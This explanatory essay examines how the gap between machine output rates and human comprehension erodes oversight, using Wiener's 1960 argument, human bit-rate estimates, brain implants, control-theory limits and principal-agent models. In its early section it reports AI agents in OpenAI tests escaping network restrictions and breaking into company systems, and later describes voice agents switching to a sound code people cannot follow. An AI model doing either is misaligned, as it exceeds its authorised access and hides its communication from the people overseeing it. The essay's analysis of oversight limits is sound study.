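# Power imbalances from the gap between machine information rates and human comprehension

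## The two rates and the kinds of power at stake

Computers produce, exchange and act on information much faster than people can read it, let alone understand it. People who have the right to approve, correct or stop what a machine does have little real power if they cannot understand what they are deciding about. Control may then shift to the machine, or to whoever owns it and set its goals. This concern is older than modern AI, but it has grown with AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction between steps.

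Suppose a bank employee must approve every account freeze that a fraud-detection program proposes. Ten proposals arrive each minute, each with a file of transactions, and she needs four minutes per file to tell a thief from a customer on holiday. She can judge only 15 of the 600 proposals that arrive each hour. Reviewing the other 585 would take another 39 hours, during which thousands more would arrive. She can let the queue grow while thieves empty some of the accounts in it, read a few files and approve the rest unread, or click "approve" every six seconds. In the bank's records, those 600 clicks would look the same as 600 considered decisions.

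### The terms

Information bandwidth is the amount of information a person, machine or channel can take in or put out per unit of time, expressed in bits per second when it can be measured. Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it. A fast reader who opens her post once a week has high bandwidth but also high latency. A shortage of bandwidth can cause latency. For example, when a bank receives more files than its staff have time to read, the files pile up and the last one is answered days late.

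Understanding a file also takes more than taking it in. Comprehension means grasping a decision well enough to explain it and to notice when it is wrong. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about who controls the most advanced AI systems, gives an example. Between May and July 2026, agents in internal training and security tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

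An overseer is a person whose job is to check, approve or stop what a machine does, and her verification capacity is the number of decisions she can check with understanding per unit of time. For the bank officer it is 15 an hour. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, treats this limit as a matter of cost. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of having a person verify the result falls much more slowly. Some checks therefore stop being worth paying for, even though people could still do them. The paper also argues, from firms' incentives rather than data on their behavior, that firms will deploy unchecked work and let hidden risks build up.

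The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right. Its examples involve people, such as shareholders who have limited control over their own board. A superior who is overloaded or pressed for time may rubber-stamp a proposal, approving it without the information she would need to judge it. This can be reasonable, because if her subordinate knows more and wants roughly what she wants, accepting the proposal is better than choosing without information. The bank officer has full formal authority over the freezes but no real authority on 585 of the 600 files.

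### Wiener's argument of 1960

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is a classic statement of the idea that people can lose control simply because they are slow. Wiener argues against the belief that a machine puts out only what people have put into it, and so always stays open to human interference and a change of policy.

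His counterexample is the checkers-learning programs of the day, which stopped from time to time to adjust the weight they gave each feature of a position, based on the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them, though their end game was still clumsy. The programmer had fixed the list of features but not their weights, and he could not foresee how the program would play.

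Wiener then grants that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But if understanding takes longer than the machine's task, the machine is open to criticism only in theory, because the criticism has no effect until "long after it is relevant". To prevent a disaster, people's understanding would have to keep pace with the machine's performance. Wiener compares this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and brake. He says this can happen even if the machine does not surpass human intelligence, so this part of his case rests on a difference in rates.

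Wiener argues that being able to turn a machine off, or otherwise change its course, does not help a person who lacks the information to know in time that she should. People steer by feedback, which means they act, see what happened and act again. He compares a person without that feedback to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense what position their bodies are in. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy sets a broom to carry water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in the library, he might well have drowned first.

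A duller example of Wiener's is perhaps the better one. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Latency ruins him, even though nothing in the story moves at electronic speed.

Wiener also makes an argument from slavery, which concerns ability rather than time. Masters want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also subservient, but the two are not fully compatible. Wiener supposes that a clever Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Roman kept formal authority while the Greek had real authority. Wiener offers no documented case, and the comparison shows only that such a reversal is conceivable. Unlike the argument about lateness,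 it also assumes that the slave has wishes of his own.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, attacked Wiener on this point in *Science* four months later. In the passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He did not soften this criticism when he commented on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He called that paper on the whole "a level-headed assessment" and contrasted it with some of Wiener's later papers, giving the 1960 article as his example.

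Even if Samuel is right that machines have no will, the bottle factory will still bankrupt its owner, because it does exactly what its program prescribes. His objection weakens the comparison with the slave, but not the point that human correction can come too late. It also suggests that some of the lost control may go to the people who wrote the instructions. Wiener, too, held people partly responsible. When an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said that the danger was real and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness" by people who did not work out what machines can and cannot do.

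He therefore advises that when a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that nobody has the data to intervene in time, people should first make sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

### Three relations

Wiener mostly pictures a person and a machine engaged in a joint enterprise, as the bank officer and other overseers are with the machines they oversee. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, describes operators in the same position. When AI systems execute decisions at machine speed, monitoring and approval can't keep up, and the gap between nominal and effective control widens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, describes one way this happens. A controller who receives feedback too fast to react to must act on predictions instead, and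 her predictions of a fast and complex system may be poor.

The machine gains authority in the sense that its proposals take effect without anyone examining them. Whoever chose its objective and thresholds also gains power. At the bank, that may be the fraud department or the company that sold the software. An attacker who has worked out what the program lets through might gain power too; *SoK* lists adversaries among those who can gain effective control.

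The bank's customer faces a different imbalance, between a person and an organisation that owns faster machines. A program picked out her account in a moment, and she may need days to find out why and write a letter. The program may obey the bank perfectly, and the power it yields then belongs to the bank. A trader facing a firm with quicker computers is in the same position, as is an employee whose employer monitors her work by software. One hasty approval can shift real authority from the officer to the program and also weaken the customer's position against the bank.

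Faster machines do not automatically favour whoever pays for them, though. In the United Nations University's *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala observes that sensors and continuous analytics remove the informational advantage managers used to have over a firm's owners. This appears to shift power to the owners, but Marwala doubts whether owners and boards can interpret what the systems show them.

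The gap between a regulator and a developer of AI systems is months long, and the developer may benefit because its choices stand until someone outside has assessed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a thought experiment about institutions in general, in which the technological change of 1925 to 2025 still happens but people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They would have about a tenth of the waking time to understand each development, and more pressure to act quickly. Outside investigators already face a similar shortage of time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control over AI from openly available traces, puts the pace of such work at hours, days or weeks, and concludes that investigators will need AI for the first pass while people keep the judgement.

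Faster reading would not fix every part of this imbalance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. At most laboratories, they write, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Such an outsider would lack formal authority however fast they could read. Developers are also constrained. Each company can slow itself but not its rivals, so a developer may escape its regulator and still not feel in control of the pace.

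### From a gap in rates to a gap in power

A pocket calculator outruns its owner at arithmetic and takes nothing from her. Something has to connect the rates to the power, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows in two lines of notation why the connection is not automatic. Let $\tau_{AI}$ be the usual interval between consequential changes in AI capability reaching deployment, and $\tau_{response}$ the time people need to assess such a change and respond adequately. Then

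$$\tau_{AI} < \tau_{response}$$

means that changes arrive faster than responses. It does not mean that people are losing control. A developer may release a new version every month while the regulator needs six months to study one, but if a standing restriction already covers all six versions, none of them has got away. The gap between capability and control widens when

$$\frac{dC_{AI}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{control}}{dt},$$

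that is, when capability grows faster than control does. The size of each change and the existing margin of safety therefore matter as well as the tempo. Neither $C$ has an agreed unit, so the inequality sharpens the question without answering it.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas of life because few tasks need rapid reactions or long chains of fast calculation. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with narrow tools and people keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person who must approve every action tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to a less safe competitor. But they consider such approval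 an extreme form of oversight, and one of many. Audits, automatic circuit breakers, restricted access and reversible actions do not require anyone to read at the machine's pace.

This is a serious answer to the problem of Wiener's driver, but less obviously to the bank officer's. Her difficulty is the volume of decisions, since none of the 600 requires quick reflexes. An audit would help her only if someone had time to understand enough of the sampled decisions.

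A reader commenting on *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, an online post about how slow people would look to a fast machine, similarly argues that processing information ten million times faster would not necessarily make a machine ten million times more capable. Much of what anyone wants to do in the world depends on physical processes that happen on human timescales.

A gap in rates becomes a gap in power only if it affects who knows, who decides or who acts first.

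A gap in rates gives the faster party power through knowledge if the slower party ends up ignorant of something that matters. Giving the slower party more data does not necessarily solve this. The executives Marwala describes see the same dashboard as their data scientists but are still "formally empowered yet substantively dependent" on systems they do not fully understand. The gap does not have this effect if a short summary or a small sample gives the overseer the information she needs, even if she is a thousand times slower than the machine.

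An overseer who does not understand a proposal can still refuse it, and if every unread freeze lapsed at the end of the day, the bank officer's slowness would work against the program. Who decides depends on what happens by default, what happens to her if she refuses, and her standing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can exercise control only if they have information, authority, independence and time, so an officer with hours to spare may still approve blindly if her manager punishes delay.

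Acting first can matter even when both sides understand everything, because the faster party may take something the slower one cannot get back. If the bank can lift a mistaken freeze in the afternoon with no harm done, the program's head start matters little. If the program could also send the money abroad, the officer would have to stop the transfer before it happened.

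## Measurements: how fast people and machines handle information

Researchers usually measure information in bits to compare people with machines. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so ten bits pick out one possibility from about a thousand. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behavior, from typing to competitive video games, runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. They worked from existing data rather than new experiments. According to Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, an article in Caltech's magazine, they searched studies, popular science articles and Guinness World Records for tasks that people had already timed.

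### Ten bits per second

One of their examples is a typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, she strikes ten keys a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 4.7 bits, but English is much more predictable than that. Anyone who has read "th" can make a good guess at the next letter. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* puts the real content of English at 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter, and Zheng and Meister use 1:

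$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

Expert typists seem to rely on this predictability, because their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters. Most people type more slowly than experts. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51 words a minute for 168,000 volunteers, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

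Zheng and Meister use tasks that separate looking from moving to check whether the fingers are too slow for the mind. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about $4.3 \times 10^{19}$ arrangements, or roughly $2^{65}$, so he has to take in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and his hands did little in that time. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised binary digits about 5. Meister concludes in an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

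The figure for the senses comes from the eye. A single cone, a cell that detects light in daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this information before it reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of about 10 million. With the lower estimate, the ratio of senses to behavior could be a million instead of the hundred million that Zheng and Meister report.

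That ratio compares the information rates of a person's eyes and her behavior, though, not those of people and computers. It suggests that an overseer is not limited by how much her eyes take in. A second monitor would add to visual input that already exceeds what she can use.

### What counts as a bit

The estimate depends on which actions one treats as different. If a person might do any of several things, with probabilities $p_i$, then the uncertainty about what she will do is the entropy

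$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

and it grows as one draws finer distinctions. Anyone who tracked the typist's fingers to the micron would credit her with far more than 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister avoid this by fixing a task. Two different keys are different actions, but holding a key for 91 milliseconds is the same action as holding it for 92. They then count

$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C),$$

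where $A$ is the action and $C$ is the context, meaning the task and everything she has done so far. The second term is the variation that the context cannot explain, such as random errors. It is zero for a perfect typist.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits per second for cognitive tasks but points out that this leaves out a lot, since describing even a basic posture takes far more. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Paradromics, builds brain implants with high data rates. He calculates that 14 groups of joints, with ten possible positions each and ten readings a second, produce about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats every position as equally likely at every reading. People's limbs mostly stay near where they were a tenth of a second earlier, so the corrected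 figure would be much lower, just as it was for English letters.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei, for whom the coverage mentions no such stake, raises a related objection. He told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Meister replies, in Neith's article, that this is possible in principle but that he knows of no counterexample. Sauerbrei nevertheless finds the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar likewise use the 10-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. An overseer's work consists of these tasks, so the dispute over movement hardly affects how the figure applies to it.

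Some conscious tasks also have higher rates. In one experiment, people saw drawings of 16 objects for half a second, and most could name two. Picking one noun out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so naming two objects seen in half a second gives 40 bits per second. Zheng and Meister consider their individual estimates reliable to within a factor of about two. The estimates across their survey vary more widely, from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so "about 10" is best read as an order of magnitude.

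Bits measure the size of a choice, not its difficulty, which is a deeper problem for the study of oversight. Angle jokes that Hamlet spends his whole soliloquy on a binary decision. When the bank officer in the earlier example approves or rejects a freeze, her decision carries at most one bit, but it takes her four minutes of reading. If she approved all 600 files an hour without reading them, she would click forty times as often, but her information rate would be zero because anyone could predict the next click ($H(A) = 0$). The measure therefore detects rubber-stamping, provided someone knows she would have clicked "approve" whatever the file contained.

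### Reading, speech and machine output

According to Xie and Alanwar, a young American adult reads non-fiction at 238 words a minute. This is about 20 bits per second by the calculation used for typing. Zheng and Meister give a higher rate for reading, 28 to 45 bits per second, because they derive it from eye movements. Each fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters. At five letters per word, that would mean 340 to 540 words a minute, which seems closer to the speed of a good reader with an easy text. Speed readers reach 700 words a minute, but their comprehension suffers.

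Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that speech conveys an average of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains that this rate is the information per syllable multiplied by the number of syllables spoken per second. Syllables carry between 5 and 8 bits, depending on the language. To reach 39 bits per second, speakers would need nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, but only about five at 8 bits each.

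Talking appears four times as fast as typing mostly because the two figures count information differently. Zheng and Meister note that the syllable figure ignores much of the redundancy in language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second at the level of speech sounds and about 13 at the level of words. Zheng and Meister also get 13 when they apply the calculation used for typing to speech at 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narration that listeners can follow comfortably.

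Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token is about three quarters of a word on average. Speeds differ with the model and the hardware, from tens of tokens a second to several hundred, so take 100 as an assumption. One stream then produces 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. Keeping up with it would take

$$\frac{4{,}500}{238} \approx 19$$

people, each reading a different part without a break. Even readers at the top of Zheng and Meister's range, with 540 words a minute, would have to work in teams of eight or nine. In the typist's units, the stream carries 375 bits per second.

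In September 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 simultaneous agents. If they all wrote at this speed all the time, they would produce 135 million words a minute. Keeping up would take about 570,000 people reading at any moment, or a staff of 2.4 million working 40-hour weeks. But agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish, for web pages to load and for each other. If they wrote for a tenth of the time (another assumption), 57,000 people reading at any moment would be enough. These estimates cover only reading, and checking a claim or running a piece of code would take longer.

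### Copies that learn together

Agents do not have to communicate in a form people can understand. Xie and Alanwar describe a hackathon demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents, talking in English, each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound code that no human listener could follow. Xie and Alanwar argue that language is slow because human minds are slow, and that there is no reason for two machines to keep to that rate. They also think a model's internal representation should not be language, though they acknowledge that this would make the model harder for people to audit.

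The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees a larger difference in how people and machines share what they learn. A digital model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many computers can hold identical copies of them. The copies can train on different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that each benefits from all the data. People can't do this because brains are wired differently, and the connection strengths from one wouldn't work in another. A surgeon has to explain or demonstrate what she knows, and her student has to learn it for himself.

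Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each copy passes on just one bit per weight. A person speaking at 39 bits per second would need about 800 years to say that much.

Like Angle's posture sum, the comparison exaggerates, since many of those trillion bits are probably noise or repetition, and the advice "wash your hands" may be more useful than a million of them. The method also requires copies of the same model. Agents usually keep their weights fixed while working, so they share what they discover on a job as text or through later training. People also take in more data than a comparison of texts suggests. A 20-year-old has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. But they also cite an estimate by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has received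 about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets.

A weaker form of Hinton's argument still holds after these corrections. If ten thousand doctors each learn something new in a day, none of them knows by evening what the other 9,999 have learned, whereas ten thousand copies of a model could in principle pool their new knowledge overnight. The pooled knowledge would be stored in a file, and whoever owned the file would control access to it, while no one owns a profession's knowledge in that way.

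### Why volume overstates the gap

Nobody would hire half a million readers to supervise 30,000 agents, because so much of what the agents write is repetitive. An agent repairing a program may print the same file several times, restate its plan after every step and log hundreds of passed tests. Agents on similar jobs also repeat one another.

About 72% of written English is redundant in the statistical sense, because each letter carries 1.3 bits of content out of a possible 4.7. People already exploit this redundancy when they read at 238 words a minute, so an estimate based on word count already accounts for it. Saving an overseer time requires leaving out whole passages that would not change her decision.

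A summary can do this. An agent that writes without pause produces 90,000 words in 20 minutes, which one person would need more than six hours to read, while a 500-word summary takes two minutes. The bank officer might likewise clear many more than 15 files an hour if one line, such as "same phone, same hotel booking, same trip last August", were enough to decide most of them. The next section uses formal models of control to address how little information an overseer can manage with.

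Whoever summarizes information for an overseer has to decide what to leave out before she knows what she needs. Scientists face the same problem when they write research papers. Xie and Alanwar describe a paper as research compressed for a slow reader, a linear story that omits failed experiments and most implementation details. They report a test in which researchers replaced papers with packages, designed for AI agents, that kept the raw evidence and the record of what the scientists had tried. Accuracy in answering questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, and success in reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%. The ordinary papers had evidently left out information needed to answer some questions. An overseer who relies on a summary can miss information in the same way, and if another AI system wrote the summary, she also depends on that system's reliability.

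### Brain-computer interfaces

Elon Musk wants to raise the human rate instead. His company Neuralink makes implants that record signals from the brain, and he says its long-term purpose is to make a connection fast enough for people to live in symbiosis with AI. In a passage that Zheng and Meister quote, he says "We have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow. His view assumes that people think faster than their bodies can express their thoughts.

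A person has only one thought at a time, but because she could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, she feels as though she could think them all at once. Zheng and Meister call this feeling "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, however many electrodes it had, so he might as well use a telephone. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom the paper thanks for discussions, agrees that neural engineering may never get past the limit and adds that nobody really knows why it exists.

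The interfaces measured so far are too slow to test this prediction. Zheng and Meister cite one implant that decodes intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute (1.5 bits per second) and another that decodes intended speech at up to 62 words a minute (about 5 bits per second). The speech implant is half as fast as an expert typist but slightly faster than an average one. Angle says that current implants let people chat at average typing and texting speeds.

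Other types of interface are slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, published in 2026, measured 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for the Brainfingers device and 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary mouse. The system in *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* identifies one of ten targets every four seconds, which limits it to 0.83 bits per second even without errors. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* calculates the maximum rate for a speller that reads brain responses to a flashing grid of 36 characters. Each selection carries 5.17 bits and takes at least 1.5 to 3 seconds, so the maximum is between 1.7 and 3.4 bits per second. A better language model hardly changes the information in each selection, which is fixed by the size of the grid.

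None of these interfaces reaches the expert typist's 10 bits per second. The measurements show that present devices would not close the gap, but they don't establish the brain's own limit. Zheng and Meister have to rely on the Rubik's cubes and decks of cards for that. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers this evidence suggestive but incomplete because it all comes from people using natural bodies. Experiments have yet to settle whether a faster inner stream of plans or meanings exists. Jiang expects real gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors, and then diminishing returns, because the user still has to form and confirm each intention.

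Even a perfect output channel would do little to help the bank officer, who already needs only one click per file. Her limit is on the input side, and Angle agrees with his opponents about that side. He writes that adding more input is unlikely to raise cognitive throughput because the senses already deliver much more than people can respond to.

A faster interface could also reduce its user's control. One way to gain speed is to let a machine guess what she intends. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed patient who says "sip beer" and leaves the robot to work out the movements. Angle objects that handing most of a movement to an AI copilot takes away people's agency. His company sells the alternative, but the objection does not depend on that. The more the machine fills in, the less the user decides, even though she still gives the command. Jiang adds that a high-bandwidth implant would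 pick up much that its user had not chosen to express, including emotions, words she considered and dropped, and actions she prepared and cancelled. Whoever ran the implant could then learn more about her than she had chosen to share.

Zheng and Meister expect the world to adapt to machines. Roads and intersections suit creatures that process 10 bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they write, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process kilobits per second, and people will be advised to keep out. When programs play people in tournaments of the video game StarCraft, the organisers instead limit the programs to a rate of actions that a human player can sustain.

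## Formal models: when a slower supervisor loses control

A supervisor can control a machine that handles far more information than she does, but only within limits. The most exact limit comes from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a desired state. It is the minimum rate at which information must reach whoever makes the corrections. Economic models, which are less exact, describe what a supervisor loses when she has too little time to inform herself and what it costs to keep her attentive.

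### How few bits control requires

Suppose an online shop's pricing program bases each new price partly on its own earlier prices, so that any deviation from the right price doubles every ten seconds unless someone corrects it. The manager can't see the price and has to rely on reports. If she knows it is within one dollar of the right price, ten seconds later she knows only that it is within two. A one-bit report, "too high" or "too low", halves that range to its original width. She therefore needs one bit every ten seconds, or 0.1 bits per second, and a little more if new disturbances keep moving the price.

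Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, trace the history of the general result, known as the data-rate theorem. In a simplified form, let $x_i$ be the list of a system's deviations at step $i$, $u_i$ the controller's correction and $v_i$ a random disturbance:

$$x_{i+1} = A x_i + u_i + v_i.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the deviations grow and affect each other. It has a set of eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, each of which is the factor by which one kind of error grows or shrinks per step. The controller can keep the deviations bounded only if the number of bits she receives per step, $r$, satisfies

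$$r > \sum_{|\lambda_k| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_k|.$$

Errors that die out by themselves do not enter the sum, and she can keep them bounded with almost no information.

If the shop sells 1,000 products and their prices go wrong independently, the manager needs 100 bits per second, but people act at only about 10. If one wrong exchange rate moves all 1,000 prices together, the manager has only one growing error to correct, and 0.1 bits per second is enough again. Neither figure depends on how much text the program writes. A thousand copies of a program with the same flaw could therefore be easier to control than a hundred programs that each fail differently.

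Keeping an error bounded is a low standard, since the bound may be enormous. For a single error with normally distributed disturbances of variance $\sigma^2$, holding the average squared deviation to $d$ takes at least

$$\log_2 |\lambda| + \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{d}{d-\sigma^2}$$

bits per step. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a manager who tolerates $d = 10$ needs 1.08 bits per step. She needs 1.5 bits for $d = 2$ and 4.3 bits for $d = 1.01$, and no finite rate would get her to exactly 1. The first bit or so prevents disaster and the next few buy precision. After that, more information hardly helps.

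The required messages can be very crude. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the minimum number of different messages needed to control a single error is the whole-number part of $\lambda$ plus one. If the error grows by less than a factor of two at each step, two messages are enough. With $\lambda = 1.5$ and disturbances of at most one dollar, a manager who hears only "too high" or "too low" can keep the price within four dollars of the right one forever. With $\lambda = 1.9$, she can keep it within 20 dollars.

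If disturbances can be of any size, one will eventually be too large for a fixed set of reports to express, and a controller who keeps trusting the reports will lose track of the system. In the scheme that Kostina and colleagues propose, the sender therefore occasionally uses its one bit to report whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until she finds the error.

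Latency is a separate problem from a low information rate. Kostina and colleagues extend their result to constant delays, so control can still be possible when reports arrive late. But if reports reach the manager a minute late, an error that doubles every ten seconds will have grown 64-fold before she hears of it, however many bits per second she receives.

These results are proven for linear systems and apply to AI only by analogy. An agent that misreads an instruction may do nothing wrong for an hour and then delete a database, and no constant growth factor describes that. Extensions exist for some nonlinear systems, but applying them to a fleet of AI agents would require growth factors that these papers don't estimate.

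The theorem also assumes that an encoder on the machine's side observes the deviations and describes them in the fewest possible bits, and that the controller decodes each bit correctly and can correct any deviation she finds. An overseer who reads summaries written by another AI system depends on such an encoder but has no guarantee that it works this well. The theorem therefore gives the minimum rate that an ideal supervisor needs to keep control, and a real supervisor may lose control even above that rate.

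### Variety and human feedback

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated an older and broader limit in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. A regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has as many different responses as the disturbances require. For example, a bank officer with only "approve" and "reject" buttons will handle some suspicious accounts wrongly, however long she thinks, if some need a freeze, some a phone call and some only a block on foreign transfers.

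Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn the law into a condition for companies that run AI agents:

$$V_{\text{human}} \times g \ge V_{\text{agents}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{agents}}$ is the variety of the agents' behavior, $V_{\text{human}}$ the variety people can handle unaided, and $g$ the gain from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. They also describe a paradox of deployment. Ten agents can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred in 4,950, so a company that gets better at launching agents may sooner have more than it can oversee.

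The paper's conclusion that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially" is too strong. An overseer needs separate responses only to differences that matter. A thousand harmless emails with different wording need the same response, which is to leave them alone. The size of $V_{\text{agents}}$ depends on which behaviors we count as different, as the typist's bit rate did, and the inequality gives no rule for deciding this.

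Limited human bandwidth might also affect how well AI systems learn what people want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as a channel with two stages: a person forms a judgment from what she values, then expresses it. The narrower stage limits how many bits about her wishes, $C$, get through. Suppose she might want any of $M$ things, a right guess costs nothing and a wrong one costs 1. The expected loss is then at least

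$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

If the feedback carries 4 bits, the loss is at least 0.5 with 1,024 possibilities and at least 0.75 with about a million. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so Cao infers that more labels alone cannot bring the loss below this limit.

That inference depends on the model's setup. Each piece of feedback concerns a newly drawn target, so what the system learned about earlier targets can't supply the missing information. If a hundred answers concerned one unchanging preference, they could carry up to a hundred times as much information about it as a single answer, as in a game of twenty questions. Cao also leaves measuring the capacities to future work, so the formula doesn't show how close present systems are to the limit.

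### What a poorly informed supervisor loses

Aghion and Tirole put numbers on the relation between information and authority. In their model a supervisor and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until someone investigates. (They call the two a principal and an agent; "subordinate" avoids confusion with AI agents.) Some projects would be bad enough that neither party would pick one blindly. If the supervisor informs herself, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their payoffs are

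$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

for the supervisor and

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$$

for the subordinate. $E$ is the probability that the supervisor becomes informed and $e$ the probability that the subordinate does. $B$ is what her favourite project is worth to her, and $b$ what his is worth to him. The fraction $\alpha$ measures how far their aims agree from her side: his favourite project brings her $\alpha B$ on average. From his side, her favourite brings him $\beta b$. The functions $g_P$ and $g_A$ are the costs of the effort each puts into finding out.

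The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and the supervisor is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$. Suppose $B$ is 100, $e$ is 0.9, and the supervisor's chance of being informed, $E$, drops from 0.8 to 0.05.

| | $E = 0.8$ | $E = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate's real authority | 0.18 | 0.855 |
| Supervisor's payoff before costs, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 96.2 | 82.0 |
| Supervisor's payoff before costs, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 85.4 | 30.7 |

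Real authority shifts by the same amount whether or not the supervisor and subordinate have the same aims. But the supervisor loses about 14 points if the subordinate mostly shares her aims, and about 55 if he doesn't.

The same arithmetic determines how much she checks. Each percentage point of $E$ is worth $(1-\alpha e)B/100$ to her, which is 0.19 when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and 0.73 when it is 0.3. She keeps informing herself until the effort of gaining another point outweighs that value. As a subordinate becomes more capable or more trustworthy, it is therefore rational for her to check less of his work, and real authority passes to him.

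Overload has the same effect. Suppose she divides a fixed amount of attention among 16 subordinates instead of devoting it to one. $E$ falls from 0.8 to 0.05 for each of them, but her total payoff before costs rises from 96 to about 1,310 when $\alpha$ is 0.9, and from 85 to about 490 when it is 0.3, because she now has 16 projects. An organisation can lose control of every project and still be much better off. Aghion and Tirole prove that the best size of team always overloads the supervisor somewhat. Overload works as a believable promise that she won't interfere, which encourages her subordinates to take the initiative.

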